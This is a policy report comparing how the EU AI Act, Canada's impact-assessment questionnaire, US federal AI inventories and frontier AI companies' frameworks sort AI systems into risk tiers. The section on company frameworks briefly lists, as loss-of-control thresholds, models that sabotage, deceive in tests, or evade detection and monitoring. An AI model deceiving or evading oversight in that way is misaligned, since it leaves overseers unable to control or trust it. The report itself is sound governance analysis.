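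The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the dates for high-risk systems. It postponed the rules by sixteen months for listed uses and by a year for products because the technical standards and national enforcement authorities were not ready on time. No company has to follow the high-risk rules yet. A system already on the market when they start will be exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

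The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts these together as the ninth ban.

### The test for high risk

The most detailed guide to the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines were due in February 2026, as Bollard, King and colleagues noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), and came out in May. Public consultation closed on July 23, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can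 give an authoritative reading of the Act.

A company first checks its AI system against EU product law. The system is high-risk if it is a product that certain EU laws cover, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The Commission's examples include AI in robot-assisted surgery.

An amendment has changed the Act's definition of "safety component" since 2024. The European Parliament and Council conceded that the old definition was too unclear for companies to apply and risked covering systems that posed little danger. A component now counts if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a product faster or more convenient doesn't count, unless its failure would be dangerous. The amendment also took machinery out of the Act's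 main scheme. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028.

If product law doesn't settle how a system is classified, the company turns to Annex III, which lists about 25 specific uses in eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. A system is covered only if it is intended for one of those uses, such as scoring a person's creditworthiness or deciding who gets into a university.

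The intended purpose is what the maker describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A promise that a human will check the output makes no difference at this step, because the Commission reasons that the check doesn't change what the system is for. Similarly, the Spaulding classification treats a scalpel as a critical item however careful the surgeon is.

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk tier if it does at least one of the following:

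- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a report.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching documents.

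The company decides for itself whether it qualifies. It has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, although the amendment shortened the registration form. National authorities can ask for the written assessment, overrule it, and fine a company that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

All four exemptions rest on the idea that the system doesn't materially influence the decision. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system scans visa applications and files the papers into fixed folders. It can be exempt, but not if it labels some of the papers "less useful", because the label could steer the official who reads them. For preparatory tasks, the Commission looks at how close the system's work comes to the final human decision. This test is the part of the Act that most resembles Spaulding's criterion of tissue contact. A company can't get around it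 by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses the combination.

The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting from people's records who will be a good employee is profiling, but grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily.

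### One hiring tool in ten versions

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description, and shows the recruiter the top five candidates. The AI Act lists this use under employment. The recruiter can ignore the ranking, but the European Commission classes such tools as high-risk because the ranking is a main input to the decision. The tool almost certainly profiles applicants, so it can't qualify for an exemption.

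The table shows how the Act treats different tools. Most of the cases come from the Commission's draft examples, but the first applies the Commission's general rule on human review, and the last two apply the Act's lists of bans and transparency duties to hiring.

| Change to the tool | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter must approve every ranking | High-risk | The purpose is the same |
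| It puts CVs into a searchable database without scoring them | Exempt | It doesn't affect who is chosen |
| It only confirms that lawyers are members of the bar | Exempt | It reports a fact |
| It only schedules interviews | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| It looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymized records | Exempt | The decisions are already finished |
| It looks for unusual hiring decisions by evaluating the recruiters | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
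| An employment agency uses it to match job seekers to vacancies | High-risk | It affects who gets access to work |
| Job seekers use it themselves to rank vacancies | Not a listed use | The employer has no control over it |
| It infers applicants' emotions from their faces | Probably prohibited | Emotion recognition at work is banned |
| It becomes a chatbot that answers general questions about the employer | Transparency | It talks to people but assesses nobody |

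The agency's tool and the job seeker's tool might run the same code on the same CV. They get different classes because the agency can affect which employers see the applicant, while the job seeker can ignore the advice.

A small change in what a system does can make it high-risk. A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk, because those choices affect who can get the job. A recruiter using a general-purpose chatbot might move from the exempt use to the high-risk one just by leaving the qualifications out of the prompt.

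The exemptions also overlap. In the CV database example, the Commission describes the work as a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks. Either clause would exempt the tool, so the slip doesn't change the result. But it suggests that two careful people could reach the same class for different reasons, and might reach different classes in a harder case.

### What the high-risk tier requires

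Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out what a high-risk system needs:

1. a process for finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life
2. suitable data for training and testing, including checks for bias
3. technical documentation
4. automatic logs
5. clear instructions for the organizations that use it
6. a way for people to oversee it and step in
7. appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

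The company must also run a quality management system, check that the AI system complies before selling it, and monitor it afterward. For most Annex III uses, the company does the check itself. Only biometric systems may need an outside body to do it.

These requirements are the same whether the system grades exams or evaluates evidence for the police. The high-risk tier is therefore like one of Spaulding's categories, with one minimum treatment for everything in it. But a hospital can buy a disinfectant that has passed a test for a 6-log kill of mycobacteria, whereas the Act requires "appropriate accuracy" without setting a number.

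Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The standards are late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission requested them from Europe's standards bodies in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

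### Do classifiers agree?

In the best-known test of the Act's classification, carried out in 2023 before the law was finished, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies used or might use. It couldn't clearly classify about 40 percent of them. A hospital with the same problem under Spaulding would have to sterilize all the instruments it couldn't classify or guess which ones needed it.

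That figure is now mostly of historical interest because the study used a draft of the Act. Companies now have the final wording of the exemptions and dozens of worked examples from the Commission, so the share of unclear systems is probably lower, especially in hiring, where the examples are specific. But nobody appears to have repeated the exercise on real company systems under the final law, or to have measured how often people classifying the same system independently agree. Two papers from 2026 provide indirect evidence.

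The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested how well an AI could sort generated descriptions of AI systems into the Act's four tiers. Of the systems the AI called high-risk, 82 percent were (a precision of 0.82), and it identified 88 percent of all the high-risk systems (a recall of 0.88), for a combined F1 score of 0.85. It had more trouble telling the transparency tier from the minimal one, which the researchers attributed to the lack of a clear definition in the Act.

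This is a fairly easy test, because the researchers generated the descriptions to fit the tiers. A real company may describe its product vaguely, or in a way that gets it a lighter class. The trouble with the lower tiers may also be partly due to how the researchers defined the transparency tier. They based it on closeness to critical fields, but under the Act it depends on features such as talking to people or generating media, which are usually easy to check.

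The second paper measured agreement between people. For *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently sorted the 87 requirements that the researchers identified in Articles 9 to 15. The raters were classifying parts of the law, not AI systems. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement:

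κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means two raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If they would agree half the time by chance, the lowest kappa here corresponds to agreement on 73 percent of items and the highest to about 92 percent.

The raters agreed most on which requirements concerned documentation and least on which concerned risks specific to AI, a question that took more expert judgment. The high-risk test also mixes easy and hard questions. Most people could tell whether a tool is for hiring, but they might well disagree about whether it materially influences a hiring decision. Disagreement about real systems is therefore likely to be mostly about the exemptions.

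Companies seem to have found the test confusing. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* reports that many organizations assumed any AI used in a listed field was high-risk, although it gives no figures. The draft guidelines on Annex III run to about 147 pages, while Spaulding's rule can be stated in one sentence. Medicine also has hard cases, such as the ultrasound probes that guide needles, but hospitals continue to use the Spaulding classification because most instruments are much easier to classify. The Act's test could also remain workable if hard cases are a small share of the total.

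### Too broad or too narrow?

Critics have attacked the categories from both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes in the 2026 amendment "more cosmetic than real". That description fits Annex III, because the amendment delayed the rules for the listed uses without shortening the list. It fits the changes for machinery and safety components less well, because they take some systems out of the main scheme.

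Other critics think the amendment went too far. Some civil society groups called it a retreat from hard-won rights, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes.

The strongest evidence that the list is too narrow comes from the lawmakers. In the amendment, the European Parliament and Council warn that biased tools for assessing applications for public permits or licenses can keep certain groups from using public services. They give this as an example of bias in systems outside the high-risk tier. Their remedy was to let the makers and users of such systems check for bias using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, but the amendment doesn't require them to check.

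Some boundaries also depend on whose behalf the system is used on. If an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering, the Commission says the firm is acting on its own behalf, so the system doesn't belong in the law enforcement category. If the police delegated the same work to the firm, the system could be high-risk, though the client under suspicion might have as much to lose in either case.

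The argument for a fixed list is that companies can look up a system's class before selling it. The Commission argues that the list keeps the burden off most systems in the eight fields and gives each system the same class in every EU country. If the Act instead covered any AI that poses a significant risk, authorities in 27 countries would have to decide what counts as significant, and companies might not learn whether their system was covered until after launch.

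A fixed list doesn't cover a harmful use until somebody adds it. The Commission has to review the list every year and can add uses without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. This is fairly quick for legislation, but new bans take longer because they require an amendment to the Act. The ban on "nudification" apps took effect more than two years after the Act became law, by which time the apps were already widespread.

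Legal certainty justifies the list of uses better than it justifies the exemptions. The class of a system with a listed use can depend on whether the system materially influences a decision. The company makes that judgment itself, and it saves a lot of money if the answer is no. A hospital technician has no such stake in classifying a scalpel as noncritical. The public register and the threat of fines should discourage the worst abuses, but only if the authorities check the entries.

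### How many of Spaulding's conditions does the Act meet?

Hospitals can use just three categories because five conditions roughly hold. The Act comes closest to meeting the last one, that staff treat every used item as contaminated. It classes a tool that ranks applicants as high-risk even if nobody has found bias in it, and the maker can't change that by presenting good test results. The main gap is that systems already on the market when the rules start can still be sold without meeting them until they are redesigned.

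The Act partly meets the condition that the fact used to classify an item be visible before use. The maker has to describe the system's intended purpose before selling it, and anyone can read that description. But the maker chooses the wording, and a customer may use the system for something else, so the description is a less reliable guide for a regulator than the shape of a colonoscope is for a technician.

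The AI Act only partly meets the condition that each treatment does everything the weaker ones do. A company that isn't sure whether its system is high-risk can follow the high-risk rules anyway without leaving the public less protected. But following those rules doesn't fulfil the transparency duties, because a system can meet every requirement in Articles 9 to 15 and still produce images that nobody has marked as artificial.

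The other two conditions, one kind of harm and one route, don't hold at all. The Act covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, from faulty surgical robots to unfair exam grades. Legislators put these systems in the same tier and gave them the same list of duties, without a common scale to show that the harms are equally serious.

The Act does cover secondary contact, which Spaulding's original rule left out. Many of the harms in Annex III would happen through a person, as when a recruiter never calls the applicants a system ranked lowest. The Act counts these harms if the system materially influences the person's decision. But measuring how much a ranking influences a recruiter is harder than tracing an endoscope's path through the body.

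## How do governments tier the AI they use themselves?

When governments tier their own AI, the department that classifies a system usually also runs it and pays for the safeguards. Canada scores each project on a long questionnaire and assigns it one of four levels. The US federal government uses a single threshold, based on whether an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious consequences.

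### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions about people, or help officials make them, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. It took effect in 2019. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the directive to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring. Existing systems had until June 24, 2026 to comply with the latest version, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for AI risk management in Canada.

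Before a Canadian federal department deploys a system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
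| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Some questions are factual, such as whether the system uses personal information, while others call for judgment. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticized one completed assessment for opening with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high, with no room to explain the answer. The impact questions cover effects on rights, health, money and the environment, including how long an effect would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

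Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultations and safeguards, such as audit trails and ways to appeal. A department that earns at least 80 percent of these points takes 15 percent off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the level.

| Level | Score | Impact | Duration | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief | A published explanation of common results |
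| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Probably reversible, short-term | Review by at least one expert, notice to the people affected, documentation for staff |
| III | 51–75% | High | Hard to reverse, ongoing | As for II, plus a human final decision, staff training and approval by the department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible, perpetual | As for III, but with at least two experts, recurring training and approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

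The directive requires testing, monitoring and telling people how to challenge a decision at every level. The table uses the directive's 2023 text. The Secretariat has since revised the directive, but the Government of Canada's 2025 guide to peer review gives the same rule for experts at Levels II and III.

One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the scoring works. It covers a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, which pays people who have lost their jobs. The model sorts a backlog of claims awaiting recalculation so that officers can start with those that matter most to claimants or the program. The project scored 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation, probably on an earlier version of the tool with maximums of 126 and 46. On that scale, its mitigation score was 63 percent, too low for the deduction, so the final score stayed at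 30. That is 24 percent of 126, which made the project Level I. Three more points would have made it Level II and required the department to get an outside review.

A second Employment Insurance assessment, also for prioritizing recalculations, scored only 27 points but was rated Level II. The most likely explanation is that it used a version of the questionnaire with a lower maximum score, so 27 points was a larger share. The Secretariat has changed the questions and scoring several times, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes. A revision can therefore change a system's level even if the system still does the same thing. By contrast, no instrument changed category when CDC revised its list of disinfectants.

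### What adding up points does

Unlike a hospital using Spaulding's rule, a Canadian department can add up points for several kinds of harm, such as loss of privacy, loss of income and danger to health, so two moderate problems can together move a project up a level. But somebody has to decide how many points each harm is worth, and a project that poses one grave harm can still get a low total.

Under the current weights, a project that scored every impact point and nothing else would get 52 out of 169, or 31 percent, which is Level II. A project with no points for data could get at most 114, or 67 percent, so it could never reach Level IV, however serious the effects of its decisions. These are extreme cases, because a system that makes grave decisions about people nearly always uses data about them. But they show that the definitions of the levels don't determine a project's level. Level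 IV is for irreversible effects, for example, but having one isn't enough to put a project there. Under Spaulding's rule, by contrast, any instrument that enters sterile tissue is critical.

If a team doesn't know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score, whereas a hospital that lacks information assumes contamination.

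### Should safeguards lower the tier?

The Secretariat says that carrying out the measures required at a project's level doesn't change the level. But a department completes the questionnaire twice, once during design and again before launch, and the second result is the one that counts. Safeguards it adds in between can earn mitigation points, and enough points trigger the deduction.

Suppose a project scores 95 points for risk. That is 56 percent, or Level III, so a human must make the final decision. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score falls to 80.75, or 48 percent. The project is now Level II, so the system may decide without direct human involvement, and the project no longer needs approval from the department's top official. The deduction can never lower a project by more than one level, and it changes the level only for projects near the bottom of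 a band. A Level III project must start below about 59 percent to drop to Level II.

The Spaulding classification has no such deduction. An endoscope stays semicritical however carefully staff clean it, partly because nobody can count on the cleaning. Canada's mitigation questions have a similar weakness. *Dynamic Documentation* found that they mostly ask whether a documented process exists, so a department can earn the points for a process that doesn't work.

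The deduction is defensible because it rewards departments for building safeguards early and may rarely apply. Neither Employment Insurance project received it, nor did a project that Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), assessed at 52 points for risk and 35 for mitigation.

Some changes to a system should also lower its tier. If a department rebuilds a system so that it can approve applications but never refuse them, the system can do less to people, much as a probe that stays on the skin is less dangerous than one that goes into a wound. Adding an audit trail doesn't limit what the system can do, so a rule modeled on Spaulding would lower the tier for the first kind of change but not the second. Canada's mitigation score gives points for both kinds, such as removing identifying details from data and keeping records.

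IRCC's system for sorting visitor visa applications is an example of the first kind. It can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. Officers don't see the system's analysis, which should keep it from influencing their refusals. The department rated the system Level II overall and described its effect on rights as "little to no impact". *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared that assessment with applicants' Reddit posts. Applicants guessed at the reasons for refusals and described waits of many months that disrupted jobs and family visits. One was pregnant and wanted her parents there for the birth.

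These posts are weak evidence against the rating. People who post about a visa problem aren't typical applicants, and nothing in the posts shows that the system caused a delay or a refusal. But a system that sends some applications down a faster route affects how long people wait, and the researchers argue that the assessment doesn't adequately capture the harm of waiting.

### One line instead of a score

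The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programs
- access to critical government services
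- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for a decision. The list includes diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and assessing the risk that foreign visitors pose. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

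Agencies must do seven things for every high-impact use:

1. test it before deployment
2. complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system
3. monitor it for problems
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. give people a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate
7. take feedback from users and the public

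The list has no lighter version for less serious cases. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions. Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not meet the requirements.

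The memorandum still appears to be in force. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, November 2026) treats it as the current guidance.

### How agencies classified their systems

Federal agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies list their AI uses in a public inventory every year. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. Agencies classed 445 of them, or 12.3 percent, as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In 2024, 16.5 percent of entries fell under the Biden administration's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. These percentages are shares of inventory entries, not of all federal AI, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies leave common commercial products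 out of the individual entries unless the use is high-impact.

The share of AI uses classed as high-impact varies widely between agencies. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had most of the high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest inventory but very few high-impact entries. NASA had one among 425, which it attributed to most of its AI still being in research. Differences in mission could account for much of this variation.

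Similar systems with different classes are harder to explain. Das and colleagues found PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend, listed twice in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory, with recidivism scores as the output in both entries. The Office of Justice Programs had classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons had not. The VA listed two sets of ultrasound machines from the same Vivid line and reported the same output for both, but classed only one as high-impact. Neither VA entry included a reason. Use may differ in ways the inventory doesn't show.

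Das and colleagues also matched entries between years. Of 272 uses that agencies had put in the top category in 2024, 228 were high-impact in 2025, 16 were "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", and 28 were not high-impact. So 84 percent stayed in the top category, even though the administration and the rules had changed. Brookings matched fewer uses and got a similar figure, 85 percent. It also found eight uses that had moved up.

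The other 44 uses no longer had to meet the high-impact requirements. Agencies had to justify moving a use to the "presumed" category, but not moving it straight to the bottom category, and they gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses they moved to the bottom. The justifications were often boilerplate. The 109 justifications across the whole "presumed" category contained only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, saying in effect that the system didn't meet the definition.

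### Was the AI a principal basis?

Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades that Brookings counted by saying the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that this test was "extremely narrow".

Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but in practice human oversight is often the reason a system isn't classed as high-impact. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided that one system wasn't high-impact because its matches could serve only as investigative leads and could not determine an enforcement action. It didn't explain how analysts weigh a match. Human review is one of the seven safeguards that high-impact AI needs, so an agency can use it as a reason to skip the other six. Canada at least requires a department to have most of the safeguards on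 its list before it gets the deduction.

The agencies may often be right. An analyst who treats a match as one clue among many limits what the system can do. But the inventory rarely records how much weight staff give to an output. This matters especially for systems that determine which cases staff look at first. Das and colleagues found that agencies classed almost half of these as high-impact. For the rest, a person makes every final decision, but the system has already influenced which cases get a quick answer and which get close scrutiny.

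Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested to FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. Two officials would probably agree on the answer more often, but the test would also cover many more systems, including some that barely matter.

### Who checks the classification?

A hospital can look up a colonoscope's classification in a national guideline, but a Canadian department or US agency classifies each AI system itself, and a higher class means more work and expense for it. In Canada, staff can also see how each answer affects the score, because the online questionnaire updates the score as they fill it in, according to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023). This doesn't show that anyone manipulates the answers. Departments know their own systems best, and an outside body would struggle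 to classify thousands of them.

The US compliance deadline shows why outside checks would still help. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required safeguard information. Around the deadline, several agencies filled in more details, and some removed the high-impact label. According to Das and colleagues, the VA completed its answers for most uses and moved the others to categories that didn't require any. In July 2026, DHS retired four uses, including Hurricane Score, which could have led to stricter or looser requirements for people in its caseload. Unlike retiring a system, relabeling it leaves the risk in place unless the first label was wrong, and OMB's consolidated inventory doesn't record why a label changed.

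Canada has less data to check. Departments are supposed to publish their assessments on a government website, "and some are" there, the law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. The government's first AI register, from November 2025, covers 409 systems, but impact level isn't among the fields that *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes. The Treasury Board Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official in each department sign a summary of how a system meets the directive and submit it before launch. That would give the Secretariat something to check, although the official would still come from the department that scored the system.

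## How do AI companies sort models by capability and access?

A government department usually knows what an AI system is for before classifying it, but a company that has just trained a new model does not. The same model might draft letters, debug software and answer questions about viruses, and nobody can list everything customers will try. The leading companies therefore start with the most dangerous things the model could do, whatever its use. Their rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

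AI companies try to measure a model's hazard first, then consider exposure when they decide who may use it. Hospitals that follow Spaulding's rule instead make the same pessimistic assumption about the hazard of every used instrument and sort instruments by exposure.

### Sorting by the organism

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes also consider the hazard first when choosing safeguards. In the United States, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health describe four biosafety levels, and the organism largely determines which one a laboratory needs.

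| Level | Typical organism | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary good practice, such as washing hands |
| 2 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Restricted access, and a safety cabinet for work that could splash or spray |
| 3 | The tubercle bacillus | All open work in cabinets, and air that flows into the room |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

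The required biosafety level also depends on the kind of work. Staff can prepare a tuberculosis patient's sputum for the microscope at level 2 if nothing they do sends droplets into the air, but they need level 3 to grow the bacteria.

A laboratory can sort by hazard because it usually knows what is in the vial, whereas a hospital seldom knows what is on a used endoscope. An AI company is in between because it has the whole model on its own computers but can learn what the model can do only through tests that miss some capabilities.

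Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASL) loosely modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it required stronger protection against both misuse and theft. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because its tests could no longer rule out that the model needed those protections, though they hadn't established that it did. A hospital that can't classify an instrument can similarly process it at the stricter level.

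### Three companies' frameworks

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy, dropping its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The revision also separated what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares one threshold from the revised policy with one each from OpenAI's main framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

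| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, models that evade oversight |
| One threshold | The model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | The model could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm |
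| What it triggers | Filters against weapons requests and protection against theft of the model | Safeguards during development as well as before release | A written argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

In all three cases, the company that built the model also decides which tier it belongs to. This resembles the Canadian and US governments' arrangements, except that a company can also lose revenue to a competitor while it waits.

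OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads both, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. Leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

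Astra was the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that, with the right tools and access, Astra could meet the cybersecurity threshold in the table.

OpenAI also has a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When the company published this document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The governance framework is more explicit than the Preparedness Framework about the lower tiers.

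| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps about as much as public resources do, or assists attacks that use known methods | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably protected targets | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection |
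| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems on its own | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or runs the whole process through lab equipment | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

Each kind of harm has its own scale, so a model can be in Tier 3 for cyberattacks and Tier 1 for weapons. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to add different harms together, as Canada's questionnaire does, or give them all the same list of duties, as the EU does for high-risk systems. But the scales have no common unit. The framework doesn't establish that Tier 2 for cyberattacks is as bad as Tier 2 for weapons, although its definition of severe harm includes a rough yardstick of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

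The scales also differ in how complete they are. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. It has no tiers for manipulation because it thinks monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing before release. Google DeepMind does have a threshold for manipulation. Companies can thus disagree about whether an ability belongs in a tier system at all, whereas hospitals disagree mainly about which category an item goes in.

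### Counting computation instead

The EU uses a cruder criterion for models, which anyone with the training records can apply. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can serve many different uses, poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its maker must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's law sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

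Engineers commonly estimate the computation for training a language model like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the EU's threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, though the extra text would probably make little difference to what the model can do.

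Training compute, like tissue contact, can be known before anyone uses the model, and even before training starts. But it measures the effort put into a model, and engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. The EU AI Act allows for this by letting a company argue that its model is not dangerous and letting the European Commission designate models below the compute threshold. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a group of Chinese and international experts, avoids fixed compute thresholds. It defines frontier AI by capability and adds that the boundary changes with the tools, permissions and operating environment a model is given, which are matters of exposure.

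### One model under two names

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model at the same price. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company can offer it to everyone. Organizations that want Mythos must apply through verification programs for cyber defense or the life sciences. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos doesn't have those safeguards.

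Anthropic has two versions because many dangerous abilities are also useful. A security team looks for flaws in its own software much as an attacker would, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers also hinders defenders. Anthropic keeps the filter for the public and removes it for organizations it has checked.

Sorting only by capability would put Fable and Mythos in the same tier, because their hazard is identical. They differ in who can access them and in what the filters allow. OpenAI has similar arrangements, with Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for life scientists.

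Spaulding's rule has no equivalent of vetting, since hospitals disinfect an endoscope just as thoroughly when the next patient has a strong immune system. High-level biosafety laboratories are a closer comparison because they limit entry to trained staff. A weakness of vetting, well known in laboratories, is that an organization can pass every check and still employ someone who shouldn't have access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of how AI could contribute to biological threats, describes insiders as a distinct danger because they can bypass verification and monitoring.

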